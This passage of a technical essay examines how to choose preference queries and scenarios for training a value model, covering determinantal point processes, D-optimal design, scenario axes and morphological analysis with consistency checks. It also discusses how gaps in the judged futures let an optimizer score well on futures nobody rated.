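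Many applications look for the single most probable set instead of drawing one at random. Finding that set exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. For some constant c above zero, it is NP-hard even to find a set whose determinant is guaranteed to be within a factor of 2^(ck) of the highest.

The usual approximation is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds whichever candidate gives the largest determinant. Its guarantee is weak, since the best determinant may be larger than the greedy one by a factor of k^O(k), or k raised to a power that grows in proportion to k. The 63% guarantee for facility location does not apply because the determinant is not monotone. When the arrows have length 1, each addition leaves the determinant unchanged or lowers it.

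A convex relaxation has a better guarantee. It allows a set to include fractions of candidates, which turns the search into a smooth problem with a single peak, and then rounds the fractions to get a real set. Bıyık and colleagues round by taking the candidate with the largest fraction, conditioning on it, and repeating. They prove that the determinant for a set of k queries is within a factor of e^k of the best. For 15 queries that factor is 3.3 million, or about 2.7 per query. On random points in a square, their method did at least as well as the greedy one in 93% of trials with sets of three and 97% with sets of 20. They still used the greedy method in their main experiments because it is considerably faster.

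### Choosing queries in batches

Bıyık and colleagues wanted to select several queries at once so that people could answer them in parallel. Picking the queries the model is most uncertain about tends to yield near-duplicates, because similar queries have similar uncertainty. Like BADGE, this method can also miss regions where the model is confidently wrong.

Their 2019 method, Active DPP, uses two DPPs. The first uses the model's uncertainty about each candidate as its quality score, and the second treats all candidates as equally good. In the classification experiments, each batch of 15 had ten examples from the first DPP and five from the second, and sampling continued until people had labeled 150 examples. The uncertainty was calculated from the averaged predictions of ten neural networks.

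On an artificial problem with 1,000 points, a DPP without uncertainty scores beat random choice, and Active DPP beat both. On six real datasets, the greedy version was among the best methods on four and competitive on the other two. The other methods included core-set selection and two clustering methods. The comparison may understate how well core-set selection performs, since Bıyık and colleagues had compressed the images in two of the datasets to five numbers each, and they acknowledge that core-set selection can do better with high-quality features.

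The same paper also tested preference queries, in which a user compares two motions of a simulated robot. The four tasks were steering a simple mathematical system, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching for an object without hitting an obstacle. For each batch, the program shortlisted the 200 most informative comparisons and chose ten with a DPP. The baselines chose from the same shortlist in four other ways:

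- taking the ten most informative comparisons
- taking the central member of each of ten clusters
- clustering only the comparisons on the outer edge of the shortlist
- successive elimination, which repeatedly finds the two closest comparisons and drops the less informative one

Bıyık and colleagues measured success by the cosine between the learned weights and the simulated user's true weights. After 30 queries, the DPP scored significantly higher than every baseline on every task, except that successive elimination matched it on the mathematical system.

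*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) extended the test to five robotics tasks and up to 90 comparisons. The DPP performed best on four tasks, but successive elimination beat it on the fifth, landing a spacecraft. The batch methods took three to four seconds to generate each query, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for a method that optimized queries one at a time, although that method searched a continuous space and the batch methods searched a prepared pool. Ten people also answered 150 queries in each of two tasks, but those queries were selected using successive elimination, so the study doesn't show how well the DPP works with human answers.

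The simulated users in both papers made no mistakes, and their preferences depended only on features the learner already had, such as speed and distance to the next car. Biyik and colleagues remark that comparisons between poor motions are enough to learn the true reward if the queries cover the feature space well. That is right for these simulated users, but real users may well care about something the features omit.

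Recent results with language models are more mixed. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses a k-DPP to choose reference examples and reports only a small improvement over random choice. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) generates a pool of outputs and selects from it with a DPP. On ordinary web text, choosing the DPP's most probable set gives better combinations of quality and diversity than the alternatives, but sampling a set at random from the DPP does worse than k-means at intermediate levels of diversity. On a benchmark of ambiguous requests, the pools contained at most 42% of the correct interpretations on average. The DPP recovered about half of those, so most of the missing interpretations were never in the pool.

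### Choosing comparisons by the information they give

Statisticians use determinants to plan experiments, and many recent methods for choosing preference queries follow them. Suppose a future's score is the sum of d features times d weights. For a comparison between two futures, let x be the list of differences between their features and p the probability that a person prefers the first. The information matrix adds up what all the comparisons reveal about the weights:

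M = sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

Here x xᵀ is the d-by-d matrix of products of pairs of entries of x. A D-optimal design is the set of comparisons that maximises det(M). This shrinks the region of weights compatible with the answers, because the region's volume is proportional to 1/√det(M). The factor p(1 − p) gives more weight to close calls, much as BADGE does.

A DPP over comparisons uses nearly the same numbers. Put the lists x into a table X with one row per comparison, each row multiplied by the square root of its p(1 − p). The information matrix is XᵀX, a d-by-d table, while the DPP's kernel for the k chosen comparisons is XXᵀ, a k-by-k table. When k equals d, the two determinants are equal. For example, take two weights and two comparisons whose rows in X have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The information matrix is then

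| | |
|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0.39 |
| 0.39 | 0.19 |

and its determinant is 0.19, the same as the weight a DPP gives the pair.

With fewer comparisons than weights, det(M) is always zero because the answers leave some combination of weights undetermined. With more comparisons than weights, the DPP's determinant is always zero instead, even though the extra answers would make the estimates more precise. Adding a small number λ to the diagonal of each table, which amounts to assuming in advance that the weights are not huge, solves both problems:

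det(λI + XᵀX) = λ^(d − k) × det(λI + XXᵀ)

For a fixed k, the D-optimal choice is therefore the most probable set under a k-DPP with kernel XXᵀ + λI. With λ = 0.1, asking the same question twice has a weight of 0.21, compared with 1.21 for two unrelated questions of the same length. The weight of a repeat is above zero because asking again averages out noise. Gillenwater, Kulesza and Taskar note in *Near-Optimal MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* that the problem of finding the most probable set also arises in experimental design.

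*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a guarantee for D-optimal designs from a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz. If the planner can divide questions among the comparisons in any proportions, the design that maximizes the determinant also minimizes the largest uncertainty about any comparison in the pool. With d weights, n answers and noise of standard deviation 1 in each answer, the variance of every prediction is at most d/n. Five weights and 500 answers would give a standard error of at most 0.1.

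Much of the benefit comes from sampling directions that few candidates lie along. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) illustrates this with a three-dimensional example in which most candidates lie along two of the axes. A D-optimal design shifts weight to the third axis and does much better than uniform sampling when the reward depends on that axis.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It selects pairs of responses to compare for which xᵀM⁻¹x is large, where x is now the difference between the two responses' gradients rather than their fixed features. In the linear case this is the same as maximizing the determinant greedily, since adding a comparison multiplies det(M) by 1 + xᵀM⁻¹x. Liu and colleagues caution that such methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how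 good these approximations are for deep networks. They also describe a design that uses the determinant to choose both which people to ask and which conversations to show them.

A large determinant is not always the right goal. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that D-optimal design reduces uncertainty even about comparisons whose answer is already clear. If the model puts a town's lead at between two and six points, the estimate is imprecise, but there is little doubt about which town people prefer. Zhao and Jun instead choose the comparison with the largest

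(half-width of the confidence interval) − |estimated lead|

In one artificial problem with d separate weights, one of which is a small number ε, their rule needs about d + 1/ε² answers to get every preference right, while a standard rule based only on uncertainty needs about d/ε². With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, their rule needs about 200 answers and the standard rule about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

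Zhao and Jun also tested their rule on a public dataset of human preferences about chatbot answers, fitting a linear reward model on fixed embeddings. Over 50 runs, the model predicted held-out preferences more accurately with their rule than with the baselines. D-optimal design did well early but improved little after that.

Predicting preferences accurately doesn't guarantee a good result from an optimizer. Zhao and Jun leave open how their reward model's accuracy affects a language model trained on it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tries to address this gap by choosing comparisons according to how well the trained system will perform. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) instead minimizes the average uncertainty about chosen differences, such as those between words from the same category. All of these criteria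 depend on the features that the designer or the model provides.

### When a set has weight zero

If similarity is a dot product of d features, any set of more than d candidates has weight zero. At most d arrows can point in independent directions in d dimensions, so any further arrow lies in the space the others already span, and the box they form has zero volume. In a plane, for example, an arrow halfway between two perpendicular ones adds no volume, even though it lies 0.77 from each of them and greedy k-center might count it as a gap.

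If each of the town's five factors is coded as 1 or −1, a DPP with a dot-product kernel gives weight zero to any set of six or more towns, so it can never select all 32 cells. It also gives weight zero to the pair of a town with all five features and a town with none, because their vectors point in opposite directions and the determinant squares their similarity.

This would be harmless if the value of a town really were a weighted sum of the five codes. Rating one of the two opposite towns would determine the rating of the other, and five well-chosen ratings would determine all 32. The limit matters because factors can interact, as when people like common property only in towns that vote. Embeddings with 4,096 numbers raise the limit to 4,096 candidates. Bıyık and colleagues avoid it altogether with a Gaussian kernel,

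S_ij = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This kernel gives some weight to any set of distinct points, including all 32 cells.

No choice of kernel on the five factors helps with the residents' freedom to leave. Take two towns that agree on all five factors, one with open gates and one with locked gates. Their features are identical, so their similarity is 1, and the pair has weight

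q₁² × q₂² × (1 − 1²) = 0

Raising the quality scores doesn't change this, and neither does using a Gaussian kernel, because the distance between the towns is zero. Any larger set that contains both towns also has weight zero. A DPP on these features will never select both towns in the same set, or select one after conditioning on the other. But we need people's ratings of both towns to find out whether they care about the gates.

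The result is the same when the candidates are comparisons. For the comparison between the open town and the locked one, x is a list of zeros. It adds nothing to the information matrix, and xᵀM⁻¹x is zero, so the model treats the two towns as equally good with no uncertainty. Even if 95% of people would choose the open town, asking them would not improve a D-optimal design. The mutual information score that Biyik and colleagues use is also zero, because the model predicts a 50–50 split under every possible set of weights, so the answer can't favour one set over another.

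Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for learning from preferences, describe volume removal, an older score used to find comparisons where both answers seem equally likely. Researchers replaced it partly because it often paired very similar motions. Volume removal could select the two towns by accident, but a value model with only the five factors would have to treat a 95% majority for open gates as noise around an even split.

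Adding the missing factor, freedom to leave, as a sixth feature exposes the problem. If both towns in every comparison have the same kind of gates, the information matrix then has a row of zeros, so its determinant is zero. Zhao and Jun prove that whenever this matrix has no inverse, some change to the weights would not alter any predicted answer to the chosen queries. Here, this is true of any change to the weight on freedom to leave. Without the sixth feature, the matrix has only five rows, and its determinant can be as large as the design allows.

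Text embeddings usually turn the exact zero into a small number. If the descriptions mention the gates and have a cosine similarity of 0.96, as Frias's "withhold" and "administer" instructions do, the pair's weight is 0.08, about a thirteenth of the weight for two unrelated towns. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* recommends editing one detail of a text and checking whether the embedding separates the two versions. Someone who suspects that gates matter can run this cheap check on a few town descriptions before anyone pays for judgements, and add an explicit feature for gates if the two versions' embeddings are too similar.

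## Building scenario matrices from axes and factors

Comparing the embeddings of two edited descriptions only helps someone who already suspects gates matter. Foresight practitioners start by collecting such suspicions. A group lists the ways futures could differ and then writes futures that differ in those ways, so it can come up with a town that isn't in any existing pool.

### Two axes and four stories

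The usual procedure for scenario axes has four steps:

1. List the drivers, meaning the forces that could shape the future in question. Planners often work through the headings of politics, economics, society, technology, environment and law.
2. Rank the drivers by how important and how uncertain they are.
3. Cross the top two to make a two-by-two table.
4. Write a story for each of the four quadrants, explaining how events could lead there from the present.

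*Scenario Building*, a short guide from the French foresight centre Futuribles, recommends the technique for testing whether a policy would work in a range of environments, and lists speed and flexibility among its advantages. FoAM, a network of arts and research labs, tells its users to treat each driver as a continuum, so happiness could run from "an ocean of tears" to "all smiles".

*The current state of scenario development* (2007) credits the two-by-two table to Pierre Wack, who worked at Shell in the 1970s. Books by Peter Schwartz and Kees van der Heijden popularized it in the 1990s, and people often name it after Shell and the Global Business Network, a consulting firm. By 2007, consultants were using it by default.

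Wack ruled out some futures as well as imagining others. In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (2018), Johansen describes how Wack separated developments that were already determined from those still uncertain. By 1972, Shell's analysts had concluded that demand for oil was so far ahead of supply that closing the gap would take ten years of low economic growth. They treated rising prices as settled and dropped any scenario with stable, low prices.

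Now apply the four steps to the town in 2080. Say that the planners choose common property and long life as their axes. The stories still have to say something about voting, work and population, and the writers will fill these in with whatever seems to fit:

| Quadrant | Residents vote | Most people work | Over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common property, long lives | Yes | No | No |
| Common property, ordinary lives | Yes | Yes | No |
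| Private property, long lives | No | No | Yes |
| Private property, ordinary lives | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of these towns is believable, but together they make a poor set of queries. They are four of the 32 cells, and across them, common property always goes with voting and a small population, while long life always goes with not working. Comparing them can identify only two totals in a value model that adds up weights. One is the weight on common property, plus the weight on voting, minus the weight on a large population. The other is the weight on long life minus the weight on work. If people loved common property and disliked voting, it would be impossible to tell from their answers. Six well-chosen towns could separate all five weights.

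For more than three drivers, FoAM suggests drawing several two-axis tables. The town's five factors make ten pairs, so a table for each pair would give 40 quadrants, more than the 32 cells of the full matrix. Each quadrant would still leave three factors for the writers to set.

### What the four quadrants are for

Planners don't agree on what the table represents. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) contrasts two interpretations, a grid and frames. In a grid, each axis is a scale and a town can sit anywhere on it, so residents could own a third of the property in common and live to 100. The four stories describe only the corners. Frames are more like four ways of looking at the town's future, and there may be no meaningful halfway point between two of them. Someone who uses a grid can ask how much of it the stories leave uncovered, but it's hard to say what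 a gap between frames would be. Ramirez and Wilkinson warn that the method's apparent simplicity hides this choice.

Other critics object to how the stories come about. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, review complaints from management scholars, some of whom called scenario planning more of an art than a science. One complaint was that planners speculate about various futures in the hope of hitting on the right one. Another was that a vivid story seems more probable than it is. A story that needs five independent events, each with a 70% chance, has only a 17% chance of happening, but people who have pictured the sequence tend to rate it higher.

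For someone collecting queries, the greater worry is who decides what is plausible enough to go in the table. Wright and colleagues say that participants in these workshops negotiate what counts as plausible, and that junior staff may be reluctant to voice ideas senior managers would dislike. If the senior managers think common property only works in small towns, the group will probably include common property only in scenarios about small towns.

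Johansen argues that scenarios lean toward visible trends because each one needs a believable chain of causes and a set is limited to about four stories. This is a serious defect in defence planning, because wars are rare and seldom follow from trends. One remedy he reports is to imagine that an extreme event has already happened and then ask what conditions would have made it possible. This could also turn up new factors for the town, since a group that imagined the residents of a prosperous town trying to flee might well think of the gates.

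People also use the two-by-two table out of habit where another method would suit better. Dutch government researchers Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues (2019) write in *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* that there is no single best way to build scenarios, and that researchers used to one method may apply it repeatedly.

Defenders reply that the four stories are meant to change how participants think, not to list all possible futures. Kimbell (2015), in *Scoping the Dialogue*, reports that scholars have explained scenario work as a way of correcting biases in decision-making and helping people learn. A manager who has thought hard about one unwelcome future may cope better with another that nobody wrote down. However, Wright and colleagues cite earlier doubts about how far the standard method changes managers' minds. In any case, the defence does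 not apply to a value model, which learns only from the judgements people give. If no story has a large town with common property, its output for such a town will be a guess.

### Zwicky's table of all combinations

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, did want an inventory. He promoted morphological analysis from the 1940s until his death in 1974, applying it to rocket engines and even space law. Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, quotes him calling it "totality research", which tries to derive every solution to a problem. In outline, the method is:

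1. State the problem precisely.
2. Name the factors and list the possible levels of each.
3. Form every combination that takes one level from each factor.
4. Examine the combinations and discard those that fail.
5. Choose which of the rest to use.

Ritchey illustrates this with energy. The three factors are the forms in which energy starts, travels and is stored. Each can be kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal or nuclear, which gives 5³ = 125 cells. The cell "kinetic, electrical, chemical" could be a hydroelectric plant charging a battery, and "chemical, thermal, kinetic" could be an engine spinning up a flywheel. Because the table supplies the combinations, the reader only has to find a machine that fits each one.

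The levels of a factor should cover every possible state and overlap as little as possible. Johansen recommends fixing the two extremes first and then working out what lies between them. A yes/no factor always covers every state, since every town either has more than a million people or doesn't. But it can be too coarse, because a village and a city of 900,000 fall into the same level.

In the town example, the full matrix avoids the trouble with the four stories because it contains large towns with common property and towns that vote but have private property, whether or not anyone finds those combinations natural. But larger matrices have too many cells to examine one by one. Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, which would take about nine years of full-time work at a minute per cell.

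### Judging pairs instead of cells

Analysts get around this by judging pairs of levels. If two levels cannot occur in the same future, every cell that contains both is impossible. Ritchey credits this consistency check to Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland, who developed it independently in the 1980s.

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives the arithmetic. With N factors of v levels each, there are

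cells = v^N

pairs of levels = ½ × N × (N − 1) × v²

Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, which makes 720 judgements in total. At a minute each, they take 12 hours. The advantage grows with the matrix:

| Factors with four levels each | Cells | Pairs of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 96 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 240 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 448 |
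| 10 | 1,048,576 | 720 |

It may not be worth the trouble for a small matrix. The town has 40 pairs of levels but only 32 cells, so reading the cells one by one is quicker.

Rejecting one pair in the ten-factor matrix removes a sixteenth of all the cells, or 65,536. A cell survives only if all 45 of its pairs pass. If analysts reject 10% of pairs at random, about 0.9% of the cells survive, or roughly 9,200. If they reject 20%, only about 46 of the more than one million cells survive. Real rejections are not random, but this explains why the check can shrink a matrix so drastically, and why slightly stricter analysts can leave far fewer futures.

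Ritchey writes that between 1% and 10% of cells usually survive, and he warns beginners against finding conflicts everywhere. He advises asking first whether two factors constrain each other directly. If they are connected only through a third factor, the check will account for that connection when it reaches the third factor, and adding a direct conflict can remove futures that are possible.

Checking only pairs can also leave impossible futures in the matrix. Suppose its factors include whether a town spends half its budget on health, half on schools and half on defence. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not, and pairwise checks can't detect that, so someone still has to read the remaining cells. This error wastes a query, but for a value model that is less harmful than hiding a possible future from the people judging.

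### Logical, empirical and normative conflicts

A pair of levels can fail for different reasons. Ritchey distinguishes three.

Two options conflict logically when their meanings contradict each other. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, for example, a policy of giving everyone the same quality of shelter conflicted with a policy of building only in the largest cities, and no discovery or invention could make the two compatible.

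An empirical conflict depends on what people know about the world and what they can currently do. In a Japanese study of disaster planning, analysts ruled out preventing earthquakes, which Ritchey notes people cannot do "yet". He suggests flagging some such pairs as wild cards that emerging technology might make possible, rather than rejecting them.

A normative conflict is a judgement that two things should not go together. Fire chiefs told Ritchey's team that rescue services could be given specialized equipment without the training to use it, but that doing so would be bad policy. Others are ethical, and concern questions such as whether schools should assess pupils' moral values for particular purposes. Ritchey's earlier overview, *General Morphological Analysis* (2002), advises analysts to leave normative judgements out at first, so that they establish what is possible before they discuss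 what is desirable.

With a value model, there is an even better reason not to delete futures for being bad. The queries are meant to find out how good people think each future is. If analysts delete a bad future, the model gets no judgments of it and may give it a high score. Deleting a logically contradictory future does no such harm, because no optimizer can bring it about. The difficult cases are empirical conflicts, which appear in both of the following studies.

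### Norwegian defence planning

Johansen describes a matrix from a 2006 study, done for Norway's Chief of Defence, of the security challenges Norway might face from abroad. A small group of experts chose four factors by asking who might threaten the country, what they would want, how they would pursue it, and what resources they would need.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Actor | State; network; business enterprise; individuals |
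| Goal | Regime change; political concessions; military exercise or intelligence gathering; economic gain |
| Method | Military control of the entire territory; control of parts of it; denying access to an area; symbolic use of force; peacetime operations; attack on infrastructure or population; economic force; criminality |
| Means | Large-scale military force; limited military force; large-scale non-military force; limited non-military force; economic sanctions; other means |

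The matrix has 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 cells and 176 pairs of levels. After the consistency check, 12 cells remained. The group merged similar cells, leaving six classes of scenario: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations.

One rejected pair was a state taking military control of the entire territory. Johansen accepts that these two levels are compatible in general, but the group identified only Russia as a state that might do it. They judged that Russia lacked the capacity, then or in the foreseeable future, given the build-up it would need and the time this would give Norway and NATO to respond. They also judged that regime change would require control of the entire territory, so they removed all 192 cells with regime change as the goal, a quarter of the matrix.

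Johansen had turned to morphological analysis because trend-based scenarios handle rare, extreme events badly, yet the consistency check removed the most extreme event in the matrix. Removing it may have been reasonable for planning an army, since the forces needed to resist a strategic attack would also be useful against a full invasion. It would be a bad way to choose queries for a value model, because people would judge several kinds of attack on Norway but never the loss of its government.

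A rule in Ritchey's software would have drawn attention to the gap. Every level must be compatible with at least one level of each other factor, and if one isn't, the analysts have to add a level such as "none of the above". None of the four actors could take control of the entire territory, so the group would have had to add an unnamed actor. That would have kept the invasion in the matrix even if no one believed Russia could carry it out.

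Johansen recommends testing how the result changes when analysts revise individual judgements. He also regards the written record as one of the method's main strengths, because outsiders can trace which consideration removed which scenario. Selection by embedding leaves no comparable record, so if a k-center program never picks a town with locked gates, outsiders cannot look up the reason in a table.

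### Earth in a thousand years

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used the same method for a much longer horizon. They wanted to know what signs of technology astronomers might look for on distant planets, and they used possible futures of Earth as examples. Their first matrix describes global society with three factors:

- **Economy:** scarcity or non-scarcity
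- **Politics:** rule by one, by few, by all or by none
- **Society:** hierarchical or distributed

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 cells and 20 pairs of levels. For each pair, the language model Claude wrote short arguments for and against consistency. The researchers reviewed and corrected these arguments and made the final judgements themselves. They report that this saved a lot of time, but that some of Claude's assessments were wrong. They gave each pair a consistency score from 0 to 3 and rejected the eight pairs that scored below 2.

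Only three cells survived:

| Economy | Politics | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Rule by one | Hierarchical |
| Scarcity | Rule by few | Hierarchical |
| Non-scarcity | Rule by all | Distributed |

Twelve pairs had passed, but only eight of them appear in these three cells. For each of the other four, every level of the remaining factor conflicted with one of the pair's two levels.

A second matrix, with 360 cells and 113 pairs, describes technology using five factors, such as how far it overlaps with the biosphere and whether it has spread beyond Earth. The researchers were stricter with this matrix and kept only pairs with the top score, which eliminated 50 pairs and left 11 cells. Combining these with the three social cells gave 33 futures. They then summed up each social and technological cell in a guiding myth, such as "philosopher-king" or "technology flees Earth", and rejected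 combinations whose myths seemed incompatible. That left 16 futures, which they reduced to the final ten by merging similar ones.

The two matrices together allow 16 × 360 = 5,760 combinations, so the ten scenarios are 0.17% of the total. Even before the comparison of myths, only 0.6% had survived, which is surprisingly few for such a distant future. Ritchey observes that long-term scenario models often keep a large share of their cells, because it is hard to be confident that something will remain impossible. It seems unlikely that anyone can confidently rule out so many combinations a thousand years ahead, though the researchers needed a manageable number and don't claim that their ten scenarios are the most probable.

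Some of the missing futures are easy to imagine. The final ten scenarios include no world with rule by none, no world in which one ruler controls plentiful resources, and no world in which people share power but resources are scarce. Non-scarcity always comes with rule by all and a distributed society. If people preferred those worlds, a value model could not separate the effects of abundance, politics and equality on their preference. The four stories about the town had the same defect because the writers combined features that seemed to them to fit together. Here the consistency check caused it, even though the matrix had started with every combination.

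A rich world under one ruler is a particularly important omission. A value model trained only on the three remaining cells could easily attribute everything people liked about the third to abundance. An optimizer could then score well by producing abundance under a single ruler, even though nobody had judged such a world.

The researchers deliberately left out human extinction. They were studying how people and technology shape each other, so they assumed that people still exist. They acknowledge that the remains of dead civilizations might be the most prominent signs of technology in the galaxy, but leave them for a later study. The omission makes sense in astronomy, but anyone who reused the ten scenarios as queries would collect no judgements about extinction. The value model would then have to extrapolate from worlds with people in them.

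### How complete is a complete matrix?

Zwicky's promise of totality holds for the factors and levels in the table. If each factor's levels cover all of its possible states, the matrix is exhaustive in the sense that every future belongs to some cell. Haqq-Misra and colleagues make this argument for their economic factor, since scarcity and non-scarcity leave no third option.

But each cell covers many futures, and these can include both very good and very bad ones. If ten more yes/no factors matter to people and nobody has named them, each cell contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of future that the matrix does not separate. The towns with open and locked gates, for example, share a cell.

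Catch-all levels have a similar problem. Johansen's list of means is complete because it ends with "other means", but a person cannot judge a future described that way. Somebody has to pick an example, and the judgement of that example may not apply to the rest of the level.

The wording of the problem also limits which scenarios a matrix can include. Johansen's matrix requires an actor, so a pandemic that nobody caused on purpose has no obvious cell. He concedes that analysts can never be certain they have found every scenario. This is true of any list of factors, so a matrix is "exhaustive" only in how it combines its factors, which may themselves be poorly chosen.

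Consistency checks cause a different loss, because they remove futures that the factors do describe. Suppose analysts reject any town that has more than a million people and where most people don't work, because no large city today could run that way. This removes 8 of the 32 cells. People judge the other 24, and their answers fit a simple pattern in which not having to work adds 2 points and a large population adds 1.

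| Town | True value | Value model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Small, most people work | 0 | 0 |
| Large, most people work | 1 | 1 |
| Small, most people don't work | 2 | 2 |
| Large, most people don't work (deleted) | −3 | 3 |

The true value in the last row is low because, in this example, a million people without work would depend entirely on whoever owned the machines. The value model fits every judgement perfectly, but it scores a town in the deleted cells highest. This error would do no harm with today's technology, because a planner could not build that town, but an optimizer that could automate the city's work would have a strong reason to build it.

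In an empirical consistency check, analysts decide which futures could plausibly happen, and they do so with today's abilities in mind. A capable optimizer can change what is possible, and it searches for high-scoring futures whether or not analysts found them plausible. The check limits which futures people judge, but not which ones the optimizer can choose, unless someone also forbids it to enter the rejected cells.

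It would be safer to delete only pairs that conflict logically, and to be suspicious even of apparent logical conflicts. Haqq-Misra and colleagues treat rule by one as inconsistent with a distributed society, but a single ruler could perhaps hold all political power over people who otherwise live as equals. Whether the two levels contradict each other depends on how they are defined. Pairs that fail on empirical grounds could stay in the matrix with a label, so that people judge at least some of the futures that contain them. This leaves far more cells in the matrix, which makes it harder to choose the few that people will have time to judge.

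## Choosing a few scenarios from a large matrix

Even after consistency checks, a large matrix can still have thousands of cells, but a panel of judges may have time for only a few dozen. In *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025) observe that foresight researchers have proposed several rules for choosing the final scenarios, but none is widely established. Some rules only ensure that the chosen scenarios differ a lot from one another. Others ensure that every level, or every pair of levels, appears in at least one chosen scenario.

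### Scenarios that are far apart

A simple measure of distance between two scenarios is the number of factors on which they differ. Two towns that agree only about voting are 4 apart. A program can then look for the set of plausible scenarios with the largest distances between them. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) describes two methods of this kind, one from *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Tietje, 2005) and the other from *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015). Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort designed theirs to work even if planners are unsure how to define the factors or what stakeholders would consider diverse, and used it with CGIAR, a network of agricultural research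 centres, to build scenarios about food security and environmental change.

A set of scenarios can have the largest possible total distance and still contain near-duplicates or factors that always vary together. With four towns, a yes/no factor adds most to the total when two towns have it and two lack it, because it then separates four of the six pairs. With five factors, the total can be at most 20. The four stories from the two-by-two table reach 20, even though common property always came with voting and a small population in them. The total is also 20 for a set made of a town with all five features, a smaller copy of it, a town with none of the features, and a larger copy of that one.

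Maximizing the smallest distance instead of the total rules out such near-copies. The best four towns are then all at least 3 apart.

Distance rules can also skip a level. Suppose population has three levels, village (1), town (2) and city (3), and the program measures distance as the difference between these numbers. Two villages and two cities have a total pairwise distance of 8, while a village, a town and two cities have only 7, so the program leaves out the town. Seeve and Vilkkumaa warn that distance-based methods can omit developments that workshop participants considered relevant and plausible.

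Distances can also help grade existing sets. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) were concerned about sets whose scenarios all stay close to business as usual, and about sets that mix conservative and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. Their method, Scenario Diversity Analysis, generates sets of scenarios that differ from each other as much as possible. They also applied it to the four storylines behind the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and found that the storylines were not maximally diverse. All 40 scenarios in the report, from six modelling teams, elaborate those four storylines.

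A later study, *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024), was more favourable, finding that the six major sets it examined did relatively well. It also notes that adding scenarios can cover more of the space but can also add redundancy.

It is hard to tell from such scores whether a selection method is good, because methods tend to do well on whatever they optimize. In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) tested a method that optimizes for diversity, plausibility and comprehensiveness. They used Schelling's segregation model, a simulation in which residents move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. The method produced more diverse, plausible and comprehensive scenarios than scenario matrices, generic archetypes or clustering did. This result doesn't show that anyone made a better decision with those scenarios.

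### Including every level

Seeve and Vilkkumaa start from a different requirement, that every level of every factor should appear in at least one scenario. They also replace the yes/no consistency check with a graded one. Experts score each pair of levels from −3 (strongly inconsistent) to 3 (strongly consistent), and the consistency of a cell is the mean over its pairs:

consistency = (sum of the pair scores) / (number of pairs)

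The example is an imaginary Finnish electricity company. Three of its factors are the type of competitors it faces (four levels), the share of customers who leave each year (three levels) and the pace of digitalization (three levels), which give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells. Traditional competitors, few departing customers and gradual digitalization go well together, so all three pairs score 3 and the mean is 3. If the competitors are instead new entrants from other industries, the two pairs that include competitors score −3, the third still scores 3, and the mean is −1.

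The program keeps the six most consistent cells. In the table, "4-3-2" means level 4 of the first factor, level 3 of the second and level 2 of the third.

| Cell | Mean consistency | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1 | 3.00 | No |
| 4-3-3 | 2.67 | No |
| 1-2-1 | 2.33 | Yes |
| 2-1-1 | 2.33 | Yes |
| 3-3-3 | 2.33 | Yes |
| 4-3-2 | 2.33 | Yes |

It then looks for the fewest cells that include every level, which is a set cover problem. The first factor has four levels, so at least four cells are necessary. Each of the four chosen cells contains a level found nowhere else in the list. For example, only 1-2-1 has level 2 of the second factor. The program drops the two most consistent cells because they add no levels that the other four lack. In this example, choosing four cells from the list to maximize the total distance between them would give the same selection.

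When several sets of the smallest size are possible, Seeve and Vilkkumaa prefer the one whose least consistent member is as consistent as possible. They achieve this by giving each cell a weight and minimizing the total:

weight = K + K^(1 − q)

Here K is the smallest possible number of scenarios, which is 4 in the example, and q is 1 for cells with the lowest consistency in the list, 2 for those with the next lowest, and so on. Every weight is more than 4 and at most 5, so four cells weigh at most 20 and five weigh more than 20. The program therefore never uses five cells if four are enough. Among sets of four, a cell with q = 1 adds 1 to its basic weight of 4, as much as four cells with q = 2 add in total.

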